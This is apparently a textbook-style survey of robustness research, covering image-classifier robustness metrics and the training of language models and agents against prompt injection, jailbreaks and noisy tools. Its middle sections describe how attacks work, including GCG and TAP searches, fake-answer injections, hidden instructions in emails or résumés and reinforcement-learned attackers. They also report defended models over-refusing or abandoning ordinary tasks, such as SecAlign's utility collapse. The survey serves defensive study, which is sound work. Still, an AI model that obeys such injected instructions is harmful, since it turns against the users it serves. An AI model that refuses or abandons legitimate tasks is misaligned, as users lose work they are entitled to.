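As with ImageNet-C's mean corruption error, a better score on shifted images may only reflect higher accuracy on all images, so Taori and colleagues compare each model with the trend among ordinary models. They plot the accuracy of models without special robustness training on clean and shifted images, then fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus this prediction:

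$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose a new training method raises a model's clean accuracy from 80% to 84% and its shifted accuracy from 65% to 69%. If the trend predicts 69% shifted accuracy for a model with 84% clean accuracy, the new model's effective robustness is 69 − 69 = 0. The method is still useful, because the model gets four more shifted images in every hundred right, but any other method that raised clean accuracy to 84% would probably have done the same. Suppose another method leaves clean accuracy at 80% and raises shifted accuracy to 67%. If the trend predicts 65% shifted accuracy at 80% clean accuracy, effective robustness is 67 − 65 = 2 percentage points.

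A method can also raise effective robustness while making the model worse, if it lowers accuracy on both clean and shifted data but lowers clean accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore report relative robustness too, which is how much the method changes the model's accuracy on shifted data. In the first example, relative robustness is four points. A worthwhile robustness method should score above zero on both measures.

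"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's accuracy on the original test set predicts. On ImageNetV2, it had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to worst-case pixel changes. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted results on natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them still gave little effective robustness to new datasets.

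Adversarial training had a mixed effect on video. Taori and colleagues took frames that look nearly identical to people and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were steadier from frame to frame than their clean accuracy would predict. But the ResNet-50 versions had a relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they got fewer of the hardest frames right than ordinary models did.

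Training on synthetic variation helped on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Synthetic variation can therefore prepare a classifier for some natural shifts, but a developer can't infer which ones from a good score on corrupted images.

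### Accuracy on the line

The trend that Taori and colleagues used as a baseline is often very regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested thousands of models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse bell-curve function used in randomized smoothing, the points often fell close to a straight line. The fit had an R² (1 is perfect) of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than above it.

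Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and a linear classifier has weights $w$. The shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the means by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ (here $\beta$ is a number, not the trend curve). The two accuracies are then:

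$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}=\Phi\Big(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}=\Phi\Big(\frac{\alpha\,w\cdot\mu+\beta\,w\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\Big)$$

With many inputs, a random direction is almost at right angles to $w$, so the term with $\Delta$ nearly vanishes. This leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

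With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on clean data gets 75.8% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 91.9%. The gap between clean and shifted accuracy shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.8, although both classifiers are exactly on the line and have no effective robustness. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a training method has made a model more robust.

Under the same model, the pattern can break in two ways. An attacker who knows $w$ can choose $\Delta$ to point directly against it, so the extra term no longer vanishes and clean accuracy no longer reliably predicts accuracy under the shift. Training data from other sources may also contain information about $\Delta$, which would raise a trained model's accuracy under the shift above the line.

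There are exceptions in real data too. One test uses tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from the new one. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range considerably but didn't eliminate it. A new hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on the training hospitals' slides could therefore get one that is useless on its own.

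Results on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise also fit the line poorly, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Ordinary Gaussian noise, the most convenient synthetic shift, thus differs from many natural shifts in a way that affects the results.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when training data is noisy and contains irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on shifted data.

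### What more training data does

In the tests by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. In the best case, extra data narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

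The amount of training data can matter much more for changes of style. On ImageNet-R, models trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, although some gained far less. Large web image collections probably include many drawings and paintings, so a cartoon dog may not be a shift for a model trained on them.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 more recent models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers measured how often a change to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one, averaged over six kinds of test, including ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's styles. This error rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data lowered the rate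 by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5 points.

These figures come from comparing existing models, which also differ in design and data quality, so they don't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Averaging over six tests can also obscure a large gain on new styles when the gain on corruptions is small. The choice of images seems to matter as well as their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and had an error rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many.

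## How are language models trained to resist hostile text?

Developers train language models to resist hostile text much as they train image classifiers to resist altered pixels. They generate attacks and train the model to respond correctly despite them. Text attacks are harder to generate and to limit, and the right response depends on who wrote which words.

### Why text is harder to perturb than pixels

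Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. PGD, the many-step attack on images, follows the slope of the loss to make small changes to pixel values. If it were applied to text, almost every point it reached would fall between tokens, where there is no text. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the slope only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) ran 500 rounds of GCG for each test example, whereas Mądry and colleagues needed only seven PGD steps per training image.

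Text also has no natural measure of distance. "Pay the invoice after checking it" and "pay the invoice without checking it" differ by one word but mean different things. "Settle this bill once you've looked it over" shares almost no words with the first sentence but means the same. A limit on the number of changed words would allow many changes that alter the right answer and exclude many that don't.

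Attacks must also preserve meaning. If an attacker rewrites a request for help with a crime into a harmless question, the model does nothing wrong by answering. If an attacker deletes the account number from an invoice, no agent can pay it, so the failure doesn't measure resistance to hostile instructions.

In work on prompt injection, researchers usually limit where the attacker can write, but not how much. The attacker can put any text into an email or web page but can't change the user's request, so the right behavior stays the same.

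Continuous pixel values become a problem again when a model also accepts images. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) cite an image-based attack that succeeded against a model they had trained to resist injected text.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and disguises a request for something the developer has trained the model not to provide, such as help with a crime. The model can fully defend itself by refusing.

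In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker wrote some of the material the agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay this month's rent, and the landlord's email might contain a hidden instruction to send money to someone else. If the agent refuses to continue, the attack fails, but the rent is still unpaid. The agent has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the rest of the email.

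Filters built to stop jailbreaks can miss injections, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Chen, Piet and colleagues give the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains a hidden instruction to give it the top score.

The two kinds of attack also have different measures of how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness. For jailbreaks, the main measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. For injections, researchers measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with no attack present, and utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks on which it still does what the user asked. Attack success rate alone is not enough, because an agent that does nothing has a perfect rate of 0%.

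### Supervised fine-tuning: StruQ

Developers normally train language models on examples of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. This teaches the models to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input. *StruQ* separates the trusted prompt from the untrusted data and trains the model to follow instructions only in the prompt. Before the input reaches the model, software marks the two parts with reserved symbols and deletes any copies of those symbols from the data, so an attacker can't forge them.

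The training set starts from ordinary examples, each with a prompt, some data and a good response:

- Half of the examples stay as they are, to preserve the model's usefulness.
- A quarter get an instruction from another, randomly chosen example at the end of their data.
- The last quarter get a fake answer to the real task followed by another instruction, which suggests that the task is finished and a new one has begun.

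Examples without any data stay unchanged, because an attacker would have nowhere to insert text. The correct output is always the response to the real prompt. This is average-case training, since the injected instructions are random.

Chen, Piet and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion weights, Llama and Mistral. Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time before the training and at most 2% of the time afterwards. The models' answers stayed about as good as before. After the training, attacks that a computer optimized for each example succeeded much more often than handwritten ones. GCG's success rate against Llama fell only from 97% to 58%. The success rate of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which another language model keeps rewriting the attack, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral.

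The researchers think these attacks succeeded because they tailored the injected text to the user's task. Among TAP's injections against the trained models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the real instruction. The training injections came from unrelated examples, so the models had little practice with related ones.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels of trust to several, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. According to Chen, Piet and colleagues, OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini.

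### Preference training: SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the right response. SecAlign also shows it the response that the attacker wants, and trains it to prefer the right one. For an input that contains an injected instruction, let $g$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the response to the user's task, and $b$ the factor for the response to the injection. Training minimizes this loss:

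$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{g}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly changes in the two responses' probabilities affect the loss. At the start both factors are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right response and halves the probability of the attacker's, then with $\beta=1$ the loss falls to about 0.22.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied the original SecAlign, which had seemed to reduce usefulness very little, to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attack success rate was 0%, mostly because the agent had stopped working.

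SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, the last instruction is the user's own request, which follows a system message with general rules, so the model ignored it and returned an empty answer.

Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. First, it puts 45% of the injections at the beginning of the data and 45% at the end. The remaining 10% are fake-answer attacks, which only make sense at the end. Second, the model itself generates both training responses before the defensive training, one to the clean task and one to the injected instruction alone, so it doesn't have to imitate another model's style while it learns to ignore injections.

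| Position of injections | Source of training responses | Benign utility on AgentDojo | Attack success rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | An older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Beginning or end | The model itself | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B's benign utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, but this rise is a misleading measure of the method. Before training, the model often failed to make a usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and the training happened to fix these faults for reasons the researchers could not establish. Three other models each lost between one and about two points of benign utility.

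Meta-SecAlign was trained on general instructions and no agent tasks, so its results on AgentDojo show that the protection can carry over to a new setting. The defended model could also still work with instructions as text. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. GCG attacks still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% without a defense and 53.8% with SecAlign.

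### Representation rerouting: Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid the need for training attacks altogether. A jailbreak can take countless forms, but the harmful answers it produces have more in common. Their method, representation rerouting, changes the activations that occur while a model writes such an answer, so that it can't continue:

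1. Collect examples of harmful answers, and separately collect ordinary conversations and proper refusals.
2. Keep a fixed copy of the original model.
3. On harmful text, train the new model's activations to point in a direction unrelated to the original's.
4. On ordinary text, train them to stay close to the original's.

If $h_0$ stands for the original model's activations, $h$ for the new model's, $x_s$ for harmful text and $x_r$ for ordinary text, the loss is:

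$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text term and ends with equal weight on both terms. For models that already refuse most harmful requests, the researchers removed the requests from many training examples, leaving only the harmful answers, to produce the state a model is in after a successful jailbreak.

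Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with R2D2, a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, but a version of TAP succeeded 68.7% of the time. As with image corruptions, training on one attack gave much less protection against another. On Mistral with rerouting, GCG succeeded 11.2% of the time and TAP 17.5%. R2D2 also scored lower on a conversation benchmark, although it differs from the other Mistral models in more than its adversarial training.

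On Llama-3-8B, rerouting lowered the average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten tests, nine with an attack and one without. The model's benchmark scores fell by less than 1%, but the share of harmless requests it refused in a set of real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Training on examples from a broad category, such as illegal activities in general, protected against other harms better than training on examples of cybercrime did.

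In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later broke the defense every time by altering the numbers that represent the input tokens, which someone typing text could not do.

Rerouting is a better defense against jailbreaks than against prompt injections because the outputs it prevents must be harmful in every context. A user may ask the model to send money in one task, and an attacker may try to make it do so in another, so a developer can't just make the model unable to send money.

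### Reinforcement learning against an automated attacker

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign build their training attacks from templates. To find stronger attacks, developers train a second language model to write them. Search methods such as TAP can need hundreds of attempts for a single task, which is too slow for a large training set, while a trained model can write thousands of attacks for many tasks.

Two such attackers, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The attacker writes a group of injections for the same task, and each earns a reward $r$ of 1 if the agent does what the injection asks and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker then learns from how each injection did relative to its group:

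$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one injection in a group of six works, it gets a value of about 2.24 and each failure gets about −0.45, so the attacker becomes more likely to write similar injections. If all six fail, every reward equals the mean, so the attacker learns nothing from that group.

Well-defended models make this problem worse. RL-Hammer trains its attacker on an undefended model and a defended one together, so that some attacks succeed early on. *PISmith* encourages more varied writing and gives extra weight to rare successes. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), neither found a successful attack on frontier models. Developers therefore need a stronger attacker to find training examples for a strong model.

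The defender's training can use the same kind of reward. The defender earns 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise, including when it refuses to act.

### When more successful attacks make a worse training set

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether an attacker with more successes supplies better training data. They ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and *PISmith*, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 training tasks, each of which paired a user's request with an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, *PISmith* succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

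The researchers then trained each model on each collection, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One is a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise their injections after each response, for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, followed by benign utility on 97 ordinary tasks. The last column is for the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

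| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | *PISmith*'s attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

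Training on *PISmith*'s larger collection of attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four settings. Only one of the four differences is large, at 47.5% against 27.5% (19 tasks against 11), and even that has a wide margin of error. The other three settings differ by one or two tasks, and one of them favors *PISmith*. In the setting with the large gap, the agent trained on *PISmith*'s attacks also completed more ordinary tasks, so the other agent may have been more resistant partly because it did less. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a more robust agent, but weak evidence that it usually produces a less robust one.

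Static attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the percentages don't measure the risk on an average task.

### Many rewordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few successful strategies, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. An agent that sees thousands of rewordings of one strategy may learn to resist only that one. RL-Hammer can reward its attacker for variety, but it measures variety in the wording. Its developers reported that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. *PISmith* weakens the incentive to explore once attacks succeed often enough.

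To test their explanation, the researchers needed a way to count strategies instead of wordings:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and amounts.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate all the descriptions.
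4. For a new attack, the algorithm picks the basic strategies that match it best, and a language model grades how fully they explain it, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1.

Step 3 is called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ the basic strategies and $\Gamma$ the amounts in which they are combined, the algorithm looks for:

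$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The first term is the approximation error. The second term, the sum of the absolute values in $\Gamma$, penalizes combinations that use many strategies.

As a collection of attacks grows, it should explain unseen attacks better. RL-Hammer's collections stopped improving early, at a score of about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. PISmith's collections stopped improving or got worse after the first two of nine stages.

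PIPETTE-Red therefore adds a reward for new strategies. If $s$ is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $E$ is the score from step 4, the extra reward is:

$$r_{\text{new}}=s\,(1-E)$$

A successful attack earns a reward of 0.1 if it scores 0.9, meaning that known strategies explain it almost completely, and 0.8 if it scores 0.2. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the attacker can't earn a reward by writing gibberish. The researchers update the list of strategies every 25 training steps and keep the old ones, which stops the attacker from repeating a new trick forever or returning to an earlier one.

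PIPETTE-Red's collections reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen attacks and produced the most robust agents in all four settings. But they were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, and the attackers sampled tasks differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety. The researchers also didn't check the language model's grades against human judgments. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a closely related method that also rewards varied strategies and then trains the agent with reinforcement learning.

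### Keeping the agent useful

Every combination of standard training and the two earlier attackers lowered benign utility. The worst case was Llama-8B, which fell from 40.2% to 15.5% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. He and colleagues suggest that supervised examples show the agent correct actions but give it no feedback when it departs from them, so it may start to abandon tasks whenever ordinary data contains something that sounds like a command. Reinforcement learning gives feedback, but an agent that resists an injection and then stops too early gets the same zero reward as one that obeys the attacker.

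PIPETTE-Blue, the second half of the method, makes the feedback more specific. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. A language model grades these checks during training.

The agent also gets feedback on each token. The developers know where the injection is, so they can compute how likely each token $y$ would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

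$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{told to ignore})}{p(y\mid\text{told to obey})}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, its value is log 6 (about 1.8), and training makes the token more likely. Tokens that fit the attacker's instruction get negative values.

On Qwen3-4B, training with only the overall reward cut the success rate of the chat-imitation attack from 46.2% to 3.6% but lowered benign utility from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the checks cut attack success to 2.4% and raised utility under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%. Adding the token feedback as well cut attack success to 1.4% and raised benign utility to 65.0%, slightly above the original model's.

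The best defenses perform almost equally well against static attacks. Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE both kept the average success rate of five static attacks on AgentDojo below 1% on Llama-8B. The defenses differ more against searches that revise their attacks. SecOPD, in the table, trains an agent to act as a copy of it would without the injection.

| Model | Defense | TAP success | Genetic search success | Benign utility |
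|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

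Meta-SecAlign lowered Llama-8B's benign utility by about ten points here, much more than its developers found on other models. With PIPETTE, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed during the genetic search also fell, from 97.5% to 90.0%.

These searches adapt to the agent's behavior, but the researchers gave them no instructions aimed at PIPETTE's checks. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion weights. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and defense, so they didn't look for new weaknesses that the training may have created, as it did with KataGo.

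Defenses outside the model can reach similar attack success rates, but the agent completes fewer tasks. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any tool result it finds suspicious, cut the chat-imitation attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%. The agent then completed only 16.2% of the attacked tasks, compared with 58.1% for PIPETTE, because the discarded results also held data it needed.

### What developers do in production

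Large developers also combine automated attackers with adversarial training. He and colleagues cite as examples a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini models against prompt injection and OpenAI's 2025 account of hardening its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while trying to preserve its ability to complete legitimate tasks. In internal tests with GPT-Red, the model resisted 99.79% of injections in outside content, up from 96.23%. Since GPT-Red also supplies training attacks, this result may be weak evidence of how well the model resists very different attackers.

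OpenAI's jailbreak tests provide better evidence on that point. Half of the prompts in its static tests came from an attacker held out of training, and the attackers in its multi-turn tests were also held out and quite different from those used in training. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both. OpenAI also reports that, despite its added robustness, the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

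An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when the average success rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 34% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because on some tasks every attack fails. Both effects appear in figures that VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, whereas independent attempts would have made success nearly certain. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without the safeguards.

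Anthropic tests for prompt injection with outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, and reports results for coding, computer use and browsing separately. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but according to Anthropic it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

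## How are AI agents trained to cope with unclear users and failing tools?

Developers train agents on simulated everyday problems, such as users who leave out details, tools that time out, and incomplete or wrong results. Because these problems aren't attacks, the training usually samples them at random instead of searching for the worst one. In experiments, this training has raised accuracy under these conditions by several points, as long as the agent still succeeded often enough during training to learn from its successes.

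### Where faults enter the agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight to Friday. Something can go wrong at every step of the loop:

1. The user makes a request, but may not say which Friday, or may change the plan halfway through.
2. The agent reads the list of available tools. Two tools may have the same name, or a description may be misleading.
3. The agent chooses a tool and fills in the details. A mistake in the request can carry over into the call.
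4. The tool runs. It may time out, refuse the request, or change the booking and lose the connection before confirming.
5. The agent reads the result, which may be cut short, out of date or full of irrelevant details, and decides what to do next.

In one bug report that Zhou and colleagues collected, a user's typo ended up in the name of the tool that the agent tried to call. No such tool existed, and the software crashed.

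### How NoisyAgent works

NoisyAgent, the training method of Chen, Cai and colleagues, perturbs what users say and what tools return. Before a task starts, a language model rewrites the instructions for the simulated user, to make that user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. During the task, it turns some tool results into error messages, cuts them short, makes them wrong or pads them with unnecessary details. Training then works as follows:

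1. Begin with no noise.
2. Let the agent attempt each task 64 times. Once noise is in use, add it to some of the attempts and leave the rest clean.
3. Score every attempt. Compare noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts at the same task, and clean attempts only with other clean ones.
4. Update the agent to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.
5. Measure the robustness gap for each type of noise. When it falls below 0.05, or five percentage points, make that noise more severe and use it in more attempts, up to half of the total.

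The comparison in step 3 uses the same formula as the automated attackers in the previous section, but with a separate mean and standard deviation for the clean and the noisy attempts. For example, suppose the agent succeeds in 24 of 32 clean attempts and 8 of 32 noisy ones, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all 64 attempts were pooled, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, so every success would get a value of 1 and every failure −1. The noisy attempts would average −0.5, and training would discourage much of what the agent did in them just because those attempts were harder.

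When the groups are scored separately, the scores in each group average zero. A noisy success scores about 1.73 and a noisy failure −0.58, while a clean success scores 0.58 and a clean failure −1.73. The agent therefore learns most from the unusual attempts, where it succeeded despite the noise or failed without it.

The robustness gap in this example is 50 points, so the noise would stay at its current level. If the agent later completed 75% of clean attempts and 71% of noisy ones, the gap would be four points and the noise would increase. This rule can wrongly increase the noise for a weak agent, because an agent that fails every attempt has a gap of zero. Starting with clean tasks reduces that risk.

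### What the training achieved

Chen, Cai and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without noise. They tested both on two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for consumer services such as food delivery, and on noisy versions of these benchmarks from AgentNoiseBench. Each figure is an average over four runs.

| Tasks | Noisy test, trained without noise | Noisy test, NoisyAgent | Clean test, trained without noise | Clean test, NoisyAgent |
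|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8% | 36.4% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline | 32.5% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Telecom | 34.4% | 38.4% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Food delivery | 16.0% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| In-store services | 15.0% | 16.3% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Travel | 2.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Mean, Qwen3-8B (all rows above) | 22.1% | 25.9% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Mean, Qwen3-32B (same six sets) | 27.5% | 32.1% | 35.9% | 37.7% |

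Noise training did better in all 12 comparisons on noisy tasks and all 12 on clean ones. The gains on clean tasks are only about one to three points, so any single gain may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of the drop in clean accuracy that is common in adversarially trained image classifiers. Chen, Cai and colleagues suggest that noise makes the training tasks harder in a useful way.

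Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on retail tasks was 11.2 points lower with perturbations than without them. Training without noise widened this robustness gap to 14.7 points, because it raised clean accuracy by 11.2 points but perturbed accuracy by only 7.7. NoisyAgent brought the gap back to 11.2 points, with higher scores on both tests.

NoisyAgent also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks, averaging 11.4 per task compared with 13.7 for the agent trained without noise. On clean tasks, the numbers were almost the same. NoisyAgent's replies were about twice as long on both kinds of task. The researchers interpret this as clearer communication that saves unnecessary calls, but they didn't test whether the longer replies caused the improvement.

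Several of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench, which also divides noise into user and tool noise. The results therefore show that the agent handles noise similar to its training noise, but they give little evidence of how it handles kinds it wasn't trained on. The scores also combine both sources, so they don't show whether the agent got better at dealing with unclear users, failing tools or both.

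Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training at a much larger scale. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company where several of NoisyAgent's developers work, trained a model with 560 billion weights in more than 10,000 simulated environments, gradually adding more types and higher levels of noise. Meituan credits this with a substantial improvement in robustness. The model's main scores, such as 88.2% on the customer-service benchmark, result from the whole training process, so they don't show how much the noise training helped.

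### Why too many failures stop an agent from learning

NoisyAgent's clean attempts turn out to be essential. Chen, Cai and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and tested Qwen3-8B on food delivery tasks:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Half the attempts noisy at most, constant difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
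| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |

An agent trained only on noisy attempts barely outperformed the untrained model, even on noisy tasks. Gradually increasing the difficulty raised scores by only about a point.

In a travel-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues, training tolerated tool failures on up to 5% of calls but suffered at 10%. They attribute this to successes becoming too rare to learn from, and a rough calculation shows how this could happen. Before reinforcement learning, their 3-billion-weight model completed 12.2% of test tasks. Training compared attempts in groups of eight. If every task were equally hard, about 65% of groups would contain at least one success.

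At a 10% failure rate, about 61% of attempts include at least one tool failure, as the first section showed. If all of those attempts failed, the success rate would drop to 4.7%, and only 32% of groups would contain a success. At a 5% failure rate, 47% of groups would contain one. The agent learns nothing from groups without a success.

This calculation gives the worst case, since an agent can recover from some failures, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for plans that met either all the commonsense rules or all the user's requirements. But it shows why the failure rate per call is a poor guide to how much noise an agent can learn from. An agent could learn at a higher failure rate with a stronger model, a shorter task or a supply of clean attempts like the one the Amazon agent had.

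Wu and colleagues tested their agents only with working tools, so the experiment can show whether training with failures hurt performance when tools work, but not whether it made the agents better at handling failures.

### AgentRobustBench and its four classes

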